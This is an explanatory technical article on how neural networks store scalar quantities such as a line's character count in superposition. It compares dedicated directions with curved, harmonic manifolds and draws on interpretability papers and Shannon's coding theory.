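# How neural networks represent scalar quantities under superposition: dedicated directions and curved manifolds

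## What does it mean to store a scalar quantity in superposition?

A neural network passes information from layer to layer as lists of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each token's position. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its state at one layer and one position is an activation vector. That one vector has to hold many kinds of information, such as the language of the passage, the subject of the sentence, and whether a quotation is still open. Much of this information is yes-or-no, but some of it consists of scalar quantities, which are properties whose value is a single number in a range. Examples include a year, an angle, and the number of characters since the last line break.

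Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, usually starts from the assumption that an activation vector is a sum. Each property that the network tracks is a feature, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector *h* is

*h* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*ᵢ is a vector of length one pointing along feature *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the amount of that feature present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) has a memorable example: if one vector stands for a duck and another for a capybara, their sum can stand for a scene that contains both animals. (The sum comes out the same whichever animal is sitting on the other, so addition cannot be the whole story.)

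A later layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of *h* with *v*ᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If all the directions are perpendicular, this returns exactly *a*ᵢ. Otherwise, it returns *a*ᵢ plus a false signal, called interference, of *a*ⱼ(*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ) from every other active feature *j*. The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity extends this to vectors of any length by dividing the dot product by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

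Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, also use dot products. A head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each earlier one, and copies information mostly from the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. The angles between stored vectors therefore affect what a head can pick out.

A space of *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *m*. In superposition, a network tolerates some interference between features so that it can store far more of them than it has dimensions.

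### The toy model of 2022

The idea of superposition in its present form dates from September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Interpretability researchers had speculated about it before, and there are closely related ideas in compressed sensing (a branch of mathematics) and neuroscience. Most later work starts from the 2022 paper's demonstration and set-up.

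The input is a list *x* of *n* features. Each is zero with some probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into a vector *h* = *Wx* with only *m* dimensions, fewer than *n*. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction that feature *i* receives, so *h* is the same kind of sum as before. The network then tries to recover the input by using the same matrix in reverse:

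*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *b* is a list of constants called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the squared difference between *x* and *x*′ small, with more weight on the more important features. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the dot products between feature directions, so they show which features interfere with each other.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the *m* most important features, gives each its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and drops the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) would do much the same. PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few of these directions, called components, give the best flat summary of the cloud in that number of dimensions.

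With the ReLU, the number of features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

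The arithmetic for the pentagon also applies to curves. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.309. Corners two steps apart are at 144°, with a cosine of −0.809. Suppose that one feature is active with value 1 and that all directions have length one. The five readings are then 1 for the true feature, 0.309 for each neighbour and −0.809 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings without a bias, but removing the positive ones requires a bias. Subtracting 0.309 from every reading would remove them, but it would also cut the true reading to 0.691 and erase any feature whose value was below 0.309. The trained networks use a slight negative bias and lengthen the feature vectors to compensate.

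If two features are both at 1 and their corners have one corner between them, their vectors add up to 0.618 times the vector of the middle feature. No decoder can distinguish this from the middle feature being active alone at 0.618. Sparsity makes the arrangement worthwhile because features are rarely active together. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more of the five are active on only about 8% of inputs.

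No other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane could do much better. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the squared off-diagonal cosines in the pentagon's table sum to 7.5, the lowest total possible. Each feature effectively gets two fifths of a dimension.

The survey uses the definition of superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), which requires that feature directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. In the 2022 toy model, interference is mostly noise to be suppressed, but Prieto and colleagues point out that interference between features that tend to occur together can help, as when the word "December" in a text adds to the reading for "Christmas".

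### Looking inside a trained model

In the toy model, researchers can read the feature directions directly from *W*. They have no equivalent list for a trained language model, so they have to infer its features. The evidence about scalar quantities comes mostly from PCA and three other tools.

A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to activation vectors to read out a property they already know, such as the year a text mentions. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear function can't recover. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two sparse features share one dimension in opposite directions. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder explains at most half the variance of either.

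Patching tests what the model uses. The experimenter replaces part of an activation vector with the corresponding part of the vector from another input, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether the output changes as expected if that part held the property being studied.

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a property in advance. An SAE is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of directions used, in the hope that the directions will match the model's features. The match need not be one to one, and an SAE can use several directions to represent a single curve.

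### Value and intensity

For the duck, the coefficient *a*ᵢ records only how strongly the duck is present, or how confident the network is that there is a duck. For a count, the network has to record both the value (which number it is) and the intensity (how strongly, or how confidently, the network represents it).

If the network multiplies one direction by the count, a single coefficient has to encode both the count's value and how strongly the count is present. A count of 84 at half strength then gives the same vector as a count of 42 at full strength, and a count of zero gives the same vector as no count at all.

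Prieto and colleagues make a related distinction between presence-coding features, such as "this token is the word cat", and value-coding features, such as a map coordinate. Scaling up a presence-coding feature makes it stronger, whereas a value-coding feature comes to represent a different value. In their example, a direction encodes the cosine of an angle, and scaling it gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number that is not a cosine.

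The network can separate a count's value from its intensity by adding a fixed vector meaning "there is a count here" to the one that grows with the count. The possible vectors still lie on a straight line, but the line no longer passes through the origin. The ratio of the two coefficients now encodes the value, so halving the whole vector doesn't change it. This requires a second dimension. A curve can separate value and intensity in much the same way, with the value in the vector's direction and the intensity in its length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) interprets a language model's character count this way, taking the nearest point on the curve as the estimate and the vector's length (within the few dimensions that the curve occupies) as the model's confidence in it.

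### Two meanings of "linear"

The 2022 paper called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle is not a direction, so by that definition the finding suggested that the linear representation hypothesis, the field's working assumption, might be false.

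Chris Olah, who had worked on the toy model, replied in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that the old definition had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that the network represents two features together by adding their vectors and represents a feature more intensely by scaling up its vector. Olah thinks the second claim matters far more, because most interpretability methods would still work with small changes if some features had several dimensions, whereas researchers would have to reconsider even how to think about a network's weights if addition and scaling failed.

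A curve can satisfy the second claim without the first. One example is a circle of weekdays centred on the origin. The vector for Tuesday can be added to the rest of the activation vector without much harm if the circle's plane is nearly perpendicular to the other features, a condition that Olah notes is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Scaling the Tuesday vector moves it along a ray from the origin, and every point on that ray represents Tuesday at a different intensity. As the intensity falls, the whole circle shrinks to a point. Moving from Tuesday to Wednesday requires a change of angle.

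A feature can also be one-dimensional without being linear in Olah's sense. For example, a count stored as a length along one direction through the origin is one-dimensional, but it fails the scaling test because all its values lie on the same ray. Prieto and colleagues suggest that value-coding features may be an exception to mathematical linearity for this sort of reason.

Engels and colleagues accept the distinction and restate superposition to include curved features. The activation vector is still a sum, but each term can now have several coordinates within its own small subspace, and these subspaces must be nearly perpendicular. A feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently (as latitude and longitude roughly do) or parts that never occur together (as dog breeds do). Points spread evenly around a circle pass this test, since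 knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two options for the vertical one. Olah adds a rougher test, which is whether the representation is continuous. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it represents the days of the week as one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones.

The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to move along it, which is one for any curve. Its extrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions it occupies, which is two for a circle, three for a helix, and possibly many more for a curve that keeps bending in new directions. Olah suspected that networks learn such bends because they help separate nearby points, which on a smooth curve are almost parallel and hard to tell apart. If so, the minor components that a PCA plot leaves out could help the network distinguish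 nearby values.

### A count from 1 to 150

The running example is the character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied. In text with a fixed line width, a language model can predict the next line break only if it tracks how many characters the current line has. Suppose the count runs from 1 to 150. The model could store it in three basic ways.

The first is a dedicated direction, which represents the count as a position along a line. This uses one dimension, or two with the fixed vector described above. If the line has a fixed length, neighbouring counts are only 1/149 of that length apart, so interference from everything else in the activation vector can easily push a reading from one count to the next. In the simplest version, cosine similarity can't distinguish the counts, because the vectors for 1 through 150 all point the same way and every entry in the similarity matrix (the table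 of cosines for all pairs of values) is 1.

The second option gives each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The similarity matrix then has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and with vectors of length one, every pair of counts is the same distance apart, √2. This separates the counts very well, but it uses 150 dimensions for one number, which is far too many. It also loses the order of the counts, since 42 is no closer to 43 than to 150. Gurnee and colleagues add that this scheme would not be robust to noise in the model's estimate of the count.

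The third option is a curve through a handful of dimensions. Researchers found this representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Vectors for nearby counts overlap heavily and vectors for distant counts overlap much less, so the high values in the similarity matrix form a band along the diagonal.

Like the pentagon, this arrangement fits more vectors into a space than can be perpendicular there. But the five features of a regular pentagon can go in any order around the ring, whereas the order of a count matters. Mistaking 42 for 43 will rarely spoil a line break, while mistaking it for 120 will, so it makes sense to put the overlap between neighbouring values. A line also has only one character count at a time. The pentagon's worst failure, in which two active features add up to a third, therefore cannot happen between two values of the same count unless the model spreads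 its estimate across both.

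## How much can one dedicated direction hold?

On a dedicated direction, a network stores the value *v* of a quantity as

*x* = *a*(*v*)*p*

where *p* is a fixed vector of length one and *a*(*v*) is a number that rises with *v*. (From here on, *v* is the value itself, such as a character count, and not a feature's direction.) In the simplest case *a*(*v*) = *dv*, which puts neighbouring whole numbers a distance *d* apart.

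The scheme has several advantages. It uses only one dimension. A later layer can read *a*(*v*) with one dot product, and a single neuron with a bias can test whether a count exceeds 80. Subtracting two stored values and taking the dot product with *p* gives the difference between them, and if the spacing is even, a difference of 5 looks the same at 10 as at 140. If several parts of the network write to the same direction, the residual stream adds their contributions, which is useful for keeping a running total. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a general reason to expect directions: transformers mostly do linear algebra, and a network that used a more complicated code would need extra parameters to decode it.

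A single direction can store order especially efficiently. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) analyse a small attention model that has to output the largest number so far in its input. The attention score between two numbers is the dot product of their vectors. Since the number at the current position can also attend to itself, its vector must have a larger dot product with the vector of any larger number than with itself. Suppose that, for each pair of neighbouring numbers, the dot product of their two vectors must exceed the smaller number's dot product with itself by a set factor. Hindupur and colleagues prove that, of all the vectors that meet this condition, those with the smallest total squared length lie on one ray from the origin, each longer than the last by that factor.

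The same ray doesn't work for outputting the number once the model has retrieved it. The model takes the dot product of the retrieved vector with each number's output vector and chooses the number with the highest score. On a ray, *a*(*v*) multiplies every score equally, so the same number scores highest whatever *v* is. Adding a separate constant to each score can fix this, and so can moving the line off the origin. Hindupur and colleagues move the line by storing number *i* as (*a*ᵢ, 1), and they give number *j* the output vector (2*a*ⱼ, −*a*ⱼ²). The score is then *a*ᵢ² − (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)², which is highest when *j* = *i*. With *a*ᵢ = *i* and a true count of 42, the score is 1,764 for 42, 1,763 for 41 and 43, and −4,320 for 120. A straight line can therefore identify values in principle, but the correct number's score exceeds its neighbours' by only the square of the spacing.

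### Range against spacing

The required spacing *d* depends on the noise. Suppose that the dot product with *p* returns *a*(*v*) plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The sensible guess is the stored value nearest to the reading. For any value with neighbours on both sides, this guess is wrong whenever the error exceeds *d*/2 in either direction. This happens 62% of the time if *d* = σ, 32% if *d* = 2σ, 4.6% if *d* = 4σ and 0.3% if *d* = 6σ. For the count to be exactly right about 95% of the time, *d* can't be much below 4σ.

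If 150 counts lie on a ray from the origin at spacing *d*, their vectors have lengths from *d* to 150*d*. At *d* = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the longest vector has length 600σ. Centring the line on the origin roughly halves the maximum length, because the counts then run from −74.5*d* to 74.5*d*. By comparison, 150 perpendicular vectors need a length of only about 0.71*d* each to be a distance *d* apart.

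A counting rule in the survey by Shi and colleagues makes the trade explicit. If each of *m* coordinates lies between −*R* and *R*, and the network can tell two settings of a coordinate apart only when they differ by at least δ, then there are at most (1 + 2*R*/δ)ᵐ distinguishable vectors. With one coordinate, 150 values require *R* = 74.5δ. With two, *R* = 6δ is enough, because 13 × 13 = 169. (The rule counts points on a grid and ignores whether neighbouring counts end up next to each other.)

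Gurnee and colleagues call the choice for a one-dimensional character count "untenable": either the vectors span an enormous range of lengths, or neighbouring counts become hard to tell apart. Long vectors are a problem mainly because other features share the space. If another feature's direction has a cosine of just 0.05 with *p*, a count of 150 adds 7.5*d* to that feature's reading, or 30σ at the spacing above. This false signal changes with the count, so subtracting a constant can't remove it.

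A network could save length by spacing the values unevenly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models keep numbers in order but place larger numbers closer together, much as people seem to. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that the logarithm of a number's size accounts for 55–63% of the variation in the distances between number vectors, against 8–15% for the number of digits. Earlier work with linear probes had supported even spacing, but the 2026 paper argues that the two findings are compatible. Both papers study numbers in general, and a line break tolerates less error. If *a*(*v*) is the logarithm of *v*, the gap between 149 and 150 is about a hundredth of the gap between 1 and 2. Logarithmic spacing saves length if an error of 10% is tolerable everywhere, since about 53 steps then cover the range from 1 to 150. It saves nothing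 if the network must distinguish 149 from 150, because the smallest gap must still exceed the noise.

### What normalisation does to a line

Transformers also directly limit the use of vector length to represent a quantity, because they rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step. For simplicity, we can take this length to be one. The residual stream vector tends to grow longer from layer to layer, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason models need normalisation.

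Dividing the activation vector by its length would erase the count if the vector contained nothing else, because *a*(*v*)*p* would become *p* for every positive *a*(*v*). In a real model, the rest of the vector prevents this. Call the rest *r* and suppose it is perpendicular to *p*. After rescaling, the reading is *a*(*v*) divided by √(*a*(*v*)² + |*r*|²), so it depends on the size of *a*(*v*) relative to *r*. A count stored at length 1 gives a reading of 0.45 at a token where *r* has length 2, but 0.32 at a token that carries more other information, where *r* has length 3.

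Storing a fixed component alongside the count gives a steadier reference and again moves the line off the origin. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use this trick in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* to prove results about what transformers can compute. They store *x* as the list (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1), scaled to length one. The entries −*x* and −1 keep the average at zero, so layer normalisation has no mean to subtract. Multiplying the whole list by a positive factor before normalisation doesn't change the result, and two such vectors have a dot product of 1 only if they store the same value.

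After normalisation, the values on an offset line differ only in angle. Even an infinitely long straight line spans less than 180° (π radians) as seen from the origin, the limit Gurnee and colleagues cite. The 149 gaps between 150 values therefore average less than 1.21°, and two vectors at that angle have a cosine of 0.9998. Spacing the values evenly along the line leaves some of them closer together, because the angular gaps narrow towards the ends. The smallest gap is widest when the line's midpoint is its nearest point to the origin, at a distance of about half the line's length. The line then covers roughly 90°, with gaps of 0.77° in the middle and 0.39° at the ends.

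Offsets chosen for mathematical convenience can be far worse. If the two components are the value and the constant 1, the normalized vectors for 149 and 150 are 0.0026° apart, and their dot product falls short of 1 by about one part in a billion. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, prove that for any two different whole numbers from 0 to *T* the shortfall is at least 1/(4(*T*² + 1)²), or about half a billionth for *T* = 150. That is enough for their proofs, which assume that attention goes entirely to the highest score and that numerical precision grows with input length. In a trained model with softmax attention and 16-bit arithmetic, rounding would erase a difference this small.

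Normalisation shrinks noise already in the vector along with the signal, so it doesn't by itself destroy information about the count. The network can still overcome that noise by lengthening both the line and its offset. But normalisation fixes the total length, so a longer count vector leaves less for everything else, and lengthening it this way doesn't increase the angle between neighbouring counts.

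### Several quantities in the same dimensions

Much of the noise in superposition comes from other stored items, some of which may also be quantities. For example, suppose two quantities, A and B, each run from 0 to 1 and are stored along directions with a cosine of 0.309, like neighbouring corners of the pentagon in the toy model. If B is 0.9 and A is absent, the dot product with A's direction is 0.28. If A is present at 0.1 and B is absent, the dot product is only 0.1. Because the dot product is higher when A is absent, no threshold on it can detect A in the second case without also falsely detecting it in the first.

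If only A and B used the plane, the network could recover both exactly by reading A along the direction perpendicular to B's, and B along the direction perpendicular to A's. This stops working with a third quantity, because no direction in a plane is perpendicular to two different lines. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for quantities that vary independently around zero with equal variance. For five of them on the pentagon, reading each along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5 times the variance of one quantity. Guessing zero every time would give 5, and even the best linear readout leaves 3.

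On/off features tolerate the same overlap much better. If A and B are always either 0 or 1, the reading for A is 0 or 0.309 when A is absent and 1 or 1.309 when it is present, so a threshold of 0.65 classifies all four cases correctly. An on/off feature of size 1 can tolerate interference of nearly 0.5. For a count with 150 evenly spaced levels over the same range, the limit is 1/298, which is 149 times smaller. One other feature at full strength, whose direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the count's direction, would shift the count by more than seven characters. Two random directions in *m* dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√*m*, so the network would need about 89,000 dimensions to bring even one such error down to 1/298.

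*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* makes the same point about graded values by distinguishing two kinds of interference. Interference is alternating when only one of two features is present and the network must work out which, and simultaneous when both are present. If two independent features are each present on 5% of inputs, exactly one is present on 9.5% of inputs and both are present on 0.25%. For on/off features, a threshold can remove alternating interference. The remaining error falls with the square of the features' frequency, while the benefit of storing them falls only in proportion to it, so for rare features the error is small compared with the benefit. With graded quantities, a large value of one can still be mistaken for a small value of the other when only one is present. If their directions have a positive cosine, part of the error therefore falls no faster than the benefit,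 and making the quantities rarer doesn't solve the problem.

There is little experimental support for this contrast. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues note that the 2022 toy model, which used continuous values, tended to fit no more than five features into two dimensions, whereas a later toy model with on/off features fitted many more with little loss. They acknowledge that the later model was memorising examples that never occurred together, which would have reduced interference anyway. They also suggest that some yes-or-no properties behave like graded ones inside a model. A text is either in French or not, for example, but a model may have to accumulate evidence from many small clues, and its running estimate is a quantity.

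A ReLU can remove some of the interference even for graded values. Shi and colleagues give the example of three non-negative quantities in a plane at 120° to one another, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only one is present, at value *t*, the readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and recovers *t* exactly, however small it is. But *m* dimensions can hold at most 2*m* directions with no positive cosines among them, or four in a plane. Beyond that, some overlaps must be positive, and the network needs a negative bias, which loses small values as it did in the pentagon. This doubling is a modest gain compared with the exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions that on/off features can use.

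The repair also assumes that the quantities are rarely present together. If all three in the example have the same value, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can tell this from an empty input. A character count suits this arrangement poorly because every token in a line of text has one. Gurnee and colleagues describe the few dimensions that hold the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as densely active, and for that reason less suited to superposition. Quantities that can be negative, such as latitude, are also a poor fit. If two of them are stored in opposite directions, −0.5 of one is the same vector as +0.5 of the other.

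### Early evidence from language models

Dedicated directions may still work where coarse distinctions are enough, and there was early evidence that language models have something like them. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude in Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. For each property, they picked 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the model's answer and the activation vector at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares regression to find the directions along which the activations varied most closely with the answers.

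In Llama 2 13B, a seven-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space explained 91% of the variance in the birth years that the model gave. The best figures for the other properties ranged from 79% to 84%, except for elevation at 43%. Heinzerling and Inui call any small subspace a "direction". For birth year, a single dimension reached only 50% to 60% of the best score, and reaching 95% of it took four dimensions. That is still far fewer than the 50 to 100 principal components that earlier work on space and time in Llama 2 used.

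They next tested whether the model used these directions. For each property, they took 100 new people or places and added varying amounts of a single direction to their activation vectors, across five layers and up to four tokens. They then measured the rank correlation between the amount added and the model's answer, which is 1 if the answer always rises with the amount. In Llama 2 13B, it averaged 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude (which wraps around at 180°, so it has no single order).

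Pushing along the fifth direction moved the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year from the correct 1902 up to 2012 and down to 1880, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the 21 edit strengths that the paper lists produced only eight different years, with jumps such as 1902 to 1929 and 1968 to 2012. The model's answer for the population of the town of Zittau went from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to output numbers that are common in its training data, such as the population of the world. A rank correlation measures only order, so a high one does not show that the model can distinguish neighbouring values.

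The edits also changed properties they didn't target. Pushing along a birth-year direction changed the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for targeted properties and 0.53 for others. Interference between overlapping directions could produce this pattern, but so could a shared direction for "larger" and "smaller" that the model converts into years or metres according to context, the explanation Heinzerling and Inui propose. Some of these changes may be correct, since people born later usually die later.

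Heinzerling and Inui thought one-dimensional edits were probably too simple, because their regressions needed several dimensions. The evidence for single directions is better in tasks that depend on order. For example, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Qwen2.5-7B relies largely on one direction for each number when it compares two numbers.

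## What does a network gain by bending the line into a curve?

A curve avoids the very long vectors that a straight line needs, because the vector can change direction instead of length. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why Claude 3.5 Haiku would use several dimensions for its count. The extra dimensions improve resolution, because neighbouring counts can lie well apart even though all the vectors have similar lengths. They also help with computation, because a matrix can rotate a curve in several dimensions but can only rescale a single coordinate.

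### Resolution at a fixed length

The vector *c*(*v*) represents the value *v*. As *v* rises, the vector moves along the curve at speed |*c*′(*v*)|, the length of its derivative, so neighbouring whole numbers are about that far apart. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, a network's ability to tell neighbours apart depends on the speed divided by σ. On an evenly spaced straight line, the speed is the spacing *d*.

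Neuroscientists use the same quantity to study populations of neurons. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average activity for each value of a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. With one axis per neuron, the tuning curves together trace a path as the stimulus varies. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that the square of the path's speed is its Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely a noisy signal can locate a value among its near neighbours. (This assumes Gaussian noise with a variance of one in every direction.)

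Bending a line lets a longer one fit within the same distance of the origin, so neighbouring values can be further apart. Inside a ball of radius 1, a straight line can be at most 2 long and a circle at most about 6.3, while a curve that winds back and forth has no maximum length. Bending without adding length doesn't separate neighbours. In one simulation, Kriegeskorte and Wei placed 30 stimuli evenly along a straight line, a bent line and a folded line, all of the same length, and the Fisher information was the same for all three.

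Harmonics make the gain easy to calculate. A harmonic of frequency *k* is a sine and cosine pair that goes round its circle *k* times as the value runs through its range. For 150 counts, let θ = 2π*v*/150, and give each harmonic its own plane, perpendicular to the others. Its two coordinates are

*a*ₖ cos *k*θ and *a*ₖ sin *k*θ

where *a*ₖ is the harmonic's amplitude, the radius of its circle. The squared length of the whole vector is the sum of the *a*ₖ², whatever the count. Each harmonic moves round its circle at a speed of *k* times *a*ₖ, and since the planes are perpendicular, the squares add up:

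|d*c*/dθ|² = Σ *a*ₖ²*k*²

If the vector has length one, the squared speed is the average of the squared frequencies *k*², weighted by each harmonic's share of the squared length. The network can therefore raise the speed only by moving squared length to higher frequencies. Storing frequency 1 again in another plane would use two more dimensions and leave the speed at 1.

If the network uses only frequency 1, the 150 counts lie on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring counts differ by 2π/150 in θ and are 0.042 apart. If the network instead splits the squared length equally between frequencies 1 and 7, the curve takes four dimensions. Its squared speed is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so its speed is 5. Neighbouring counts are then 0.21 apart, five times further than on the circle, and every vector still has length 1.

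Frequency 7 alone would be faster still, with a speed of 7, but it would confuse distant counts. Advancing by 43 counts takes the vector round just over two full turns, so 42 and 85 would be as close together as neighbouring counts are on the plain circle. Adding frequency 1 prevents this by showing which of the seven turns the count is on, just as a clock's hour hand shows the hour while the minute hand shows the position within it.

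### Errors between laps

The slow harmonic separates the laps, but not by much. Over 21 counts, the fast harmonic completes 98% of a turn and returns almost to where it started, while the slow one turns by about 50°. The cosines of these angles are 0.99 and 0.64, and the vectors for two counts 21 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.81. The distance between them is 0.61, compared with 0.85 on the plain circle. A little noise causes a smaller error than on the plain circle, but somewhat more can push the reading onto the next lap and change it by about 21 counts.

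A decoder that chooses the nearest point on the curve makes roughly the following errors, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and the errors are root-mean-square values in characters:

| σ | Plain circle | Two frequencies, if the lap is right | Readings on the wrong lap | Two frequencies, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.24 | about one in a billion | 0.24 |
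| 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.2% | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 4% | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.95 | 13% | 7.7 |

Tripling the noise σ from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the error on the circle but multiplies the overall error of the two-frequency curve by about 18. At σ = 0.15, the curve is still more accurate than the circle most of the time, but its average squared error is worse because a few of its readings are very far from the true value.

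Claude Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949) describes this effect for radio and telephone signals. It treats a message as a point in one space and the transmitted signal as a point in another. If the message is a single number and the signal has several coordinates, the transmitter maps a line into a higher-dimensional space. A transmitter that sends the same number twice puts the line on the diagonal of a square and makes no significant use of the second dimension.

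Shannon compares frequency modulation (FM) to a line on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin that follows an arc from the first coordinate axis to the second, then another to the third. Each arc lengthens the line, so the same noise covers a smaller fraction of it. The line would be much longer if it wound back and forth through the inside of the sphere, which Shannon illustrates with a line that fills a square. But once the noise reaches a critical size, the receiver can't identify which stretch of the line the signal came from, and the message becomes badly distorted. Shannon calls this the threshold effect and argues that any system that makes full use of the extra dimensions will have it.

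Later engineers designed curves much like the two-frequency one, which lies in four dimensions on a flat torus, the set of points with a fixed radius in each of two planes. *Curves on torus layers and coding for continuous alphabet sources* (2012) calls the speed of such a curve its stretch. The small-ball radius is roughly how far noise can move a point before another part of the curve becomes a plausible answer. A good code needs a long curve and a large small-ball radius. *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes* (2013) notes that if the folds are too close together, decoding to the wrong fold accounts for most of the average squared error.

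In four dimensions, these two aims conflict. With the length split equally between frequencies 1 and *k*, the speed is about *k*/√2 and the distance between laps is about √2π/*k*. Their product is close to π except at the lowest frequencies, so doubling the speed halves the distance between laps. At *k* = 20, neighbouring counts are 0.58 apart but counts that differ by seven are 0.36 apart, so the network would confuse those before it confused neighbours.

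More dimensions ease the conflict. Suppose the network adds a harmonic of frequency 3 and gives a third of the squared length to each of the frequencies 1, 3 and 7. The speed falls slightly, from 5 to 4.4, and neighbouring counts are 0.19 apart. The highest similarity between counts on different laps drops from 0.81 to 0.47, so those counts are 1.03 apart instead of 0.61. This curve uses six dimensions, the same number that Gurnee and colleagues use to describe the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

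These examples also treat the count as if it wrapped around, with 150 next to 1. A network could keep the ends apart by letting the slow harmonic make only half a turn over the whole range. In the two-frequency example, this would leave the speed almost unchanged but roughly halve the distance between laps, to 0.31. (Ripples in the similarity between distant values, or ringing, are the subject of the next section.)

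Shannon's geometry applies closely to an activation vector. The squared length corresponds to signal power, and noise surrounds each point with a region of uncertainty. His theorem on the maximum rate of error-free transmission applies less well. It relies on encoding a long sequence of messages as one signal with very many coordinates, and the delay grows without limit as a code approaches the maximum rate. A network, however, has to store one count in a few dimensions at each token so that the next layer can use it. Shannon also assumes random thermal noise, whereas much of the noise in superposition comes from other features and may depend on the text.

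A good code for the 150 counts also differs from the one in Shannon's proof, which chooses the signals at random. Random vectors would discard the order of the counts, and in six dimensions no single matrix could map every count's vector to the vector for the next count.

### Shifting every value with one matrix

A harmonic makes such a matrix possible. For frequency 1, the vector for count *v* is (cos θ, sin θ). To add *s* to the count, the network has to advance the angle by φ = 2π*s*/150. The rules for the cosine and sine of a sum give

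cos(θ + φ) = cos φ cos θ − sin φ sin θ

sin(θ + φ) = sin φ cos θ + cos φ sin θ

The right-hand sides multiply the old coordinates by cos φ and sin φ, which depend on the shift but not on the count. In matrix form,

*c*(*v* + *s*) = *R c*(*v*), where *R* has the rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ).

To add 5, the network rotates the vector by 12°, whether the count is 10 or 140. For a harmonic of frequency *k*, the angle is *k* times as large, so the frequency-7 harmonic turns by 84°. A single larger matrix can rotate all the harmonics at once, each in its own plane.

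On a single axis through the origin, a matrix multiplies by one number *m*. To add *s* to every count *v*, it would have to satisfy *mdv* = *d*(*v* + *s*), which gives *m* = 1 + *s*/*v*. Adding 5 to a count of 10 requires multiplying by 1.5, but adding 5 to 100 requires multiplying by 1.05, so no fixed *m* works for both.

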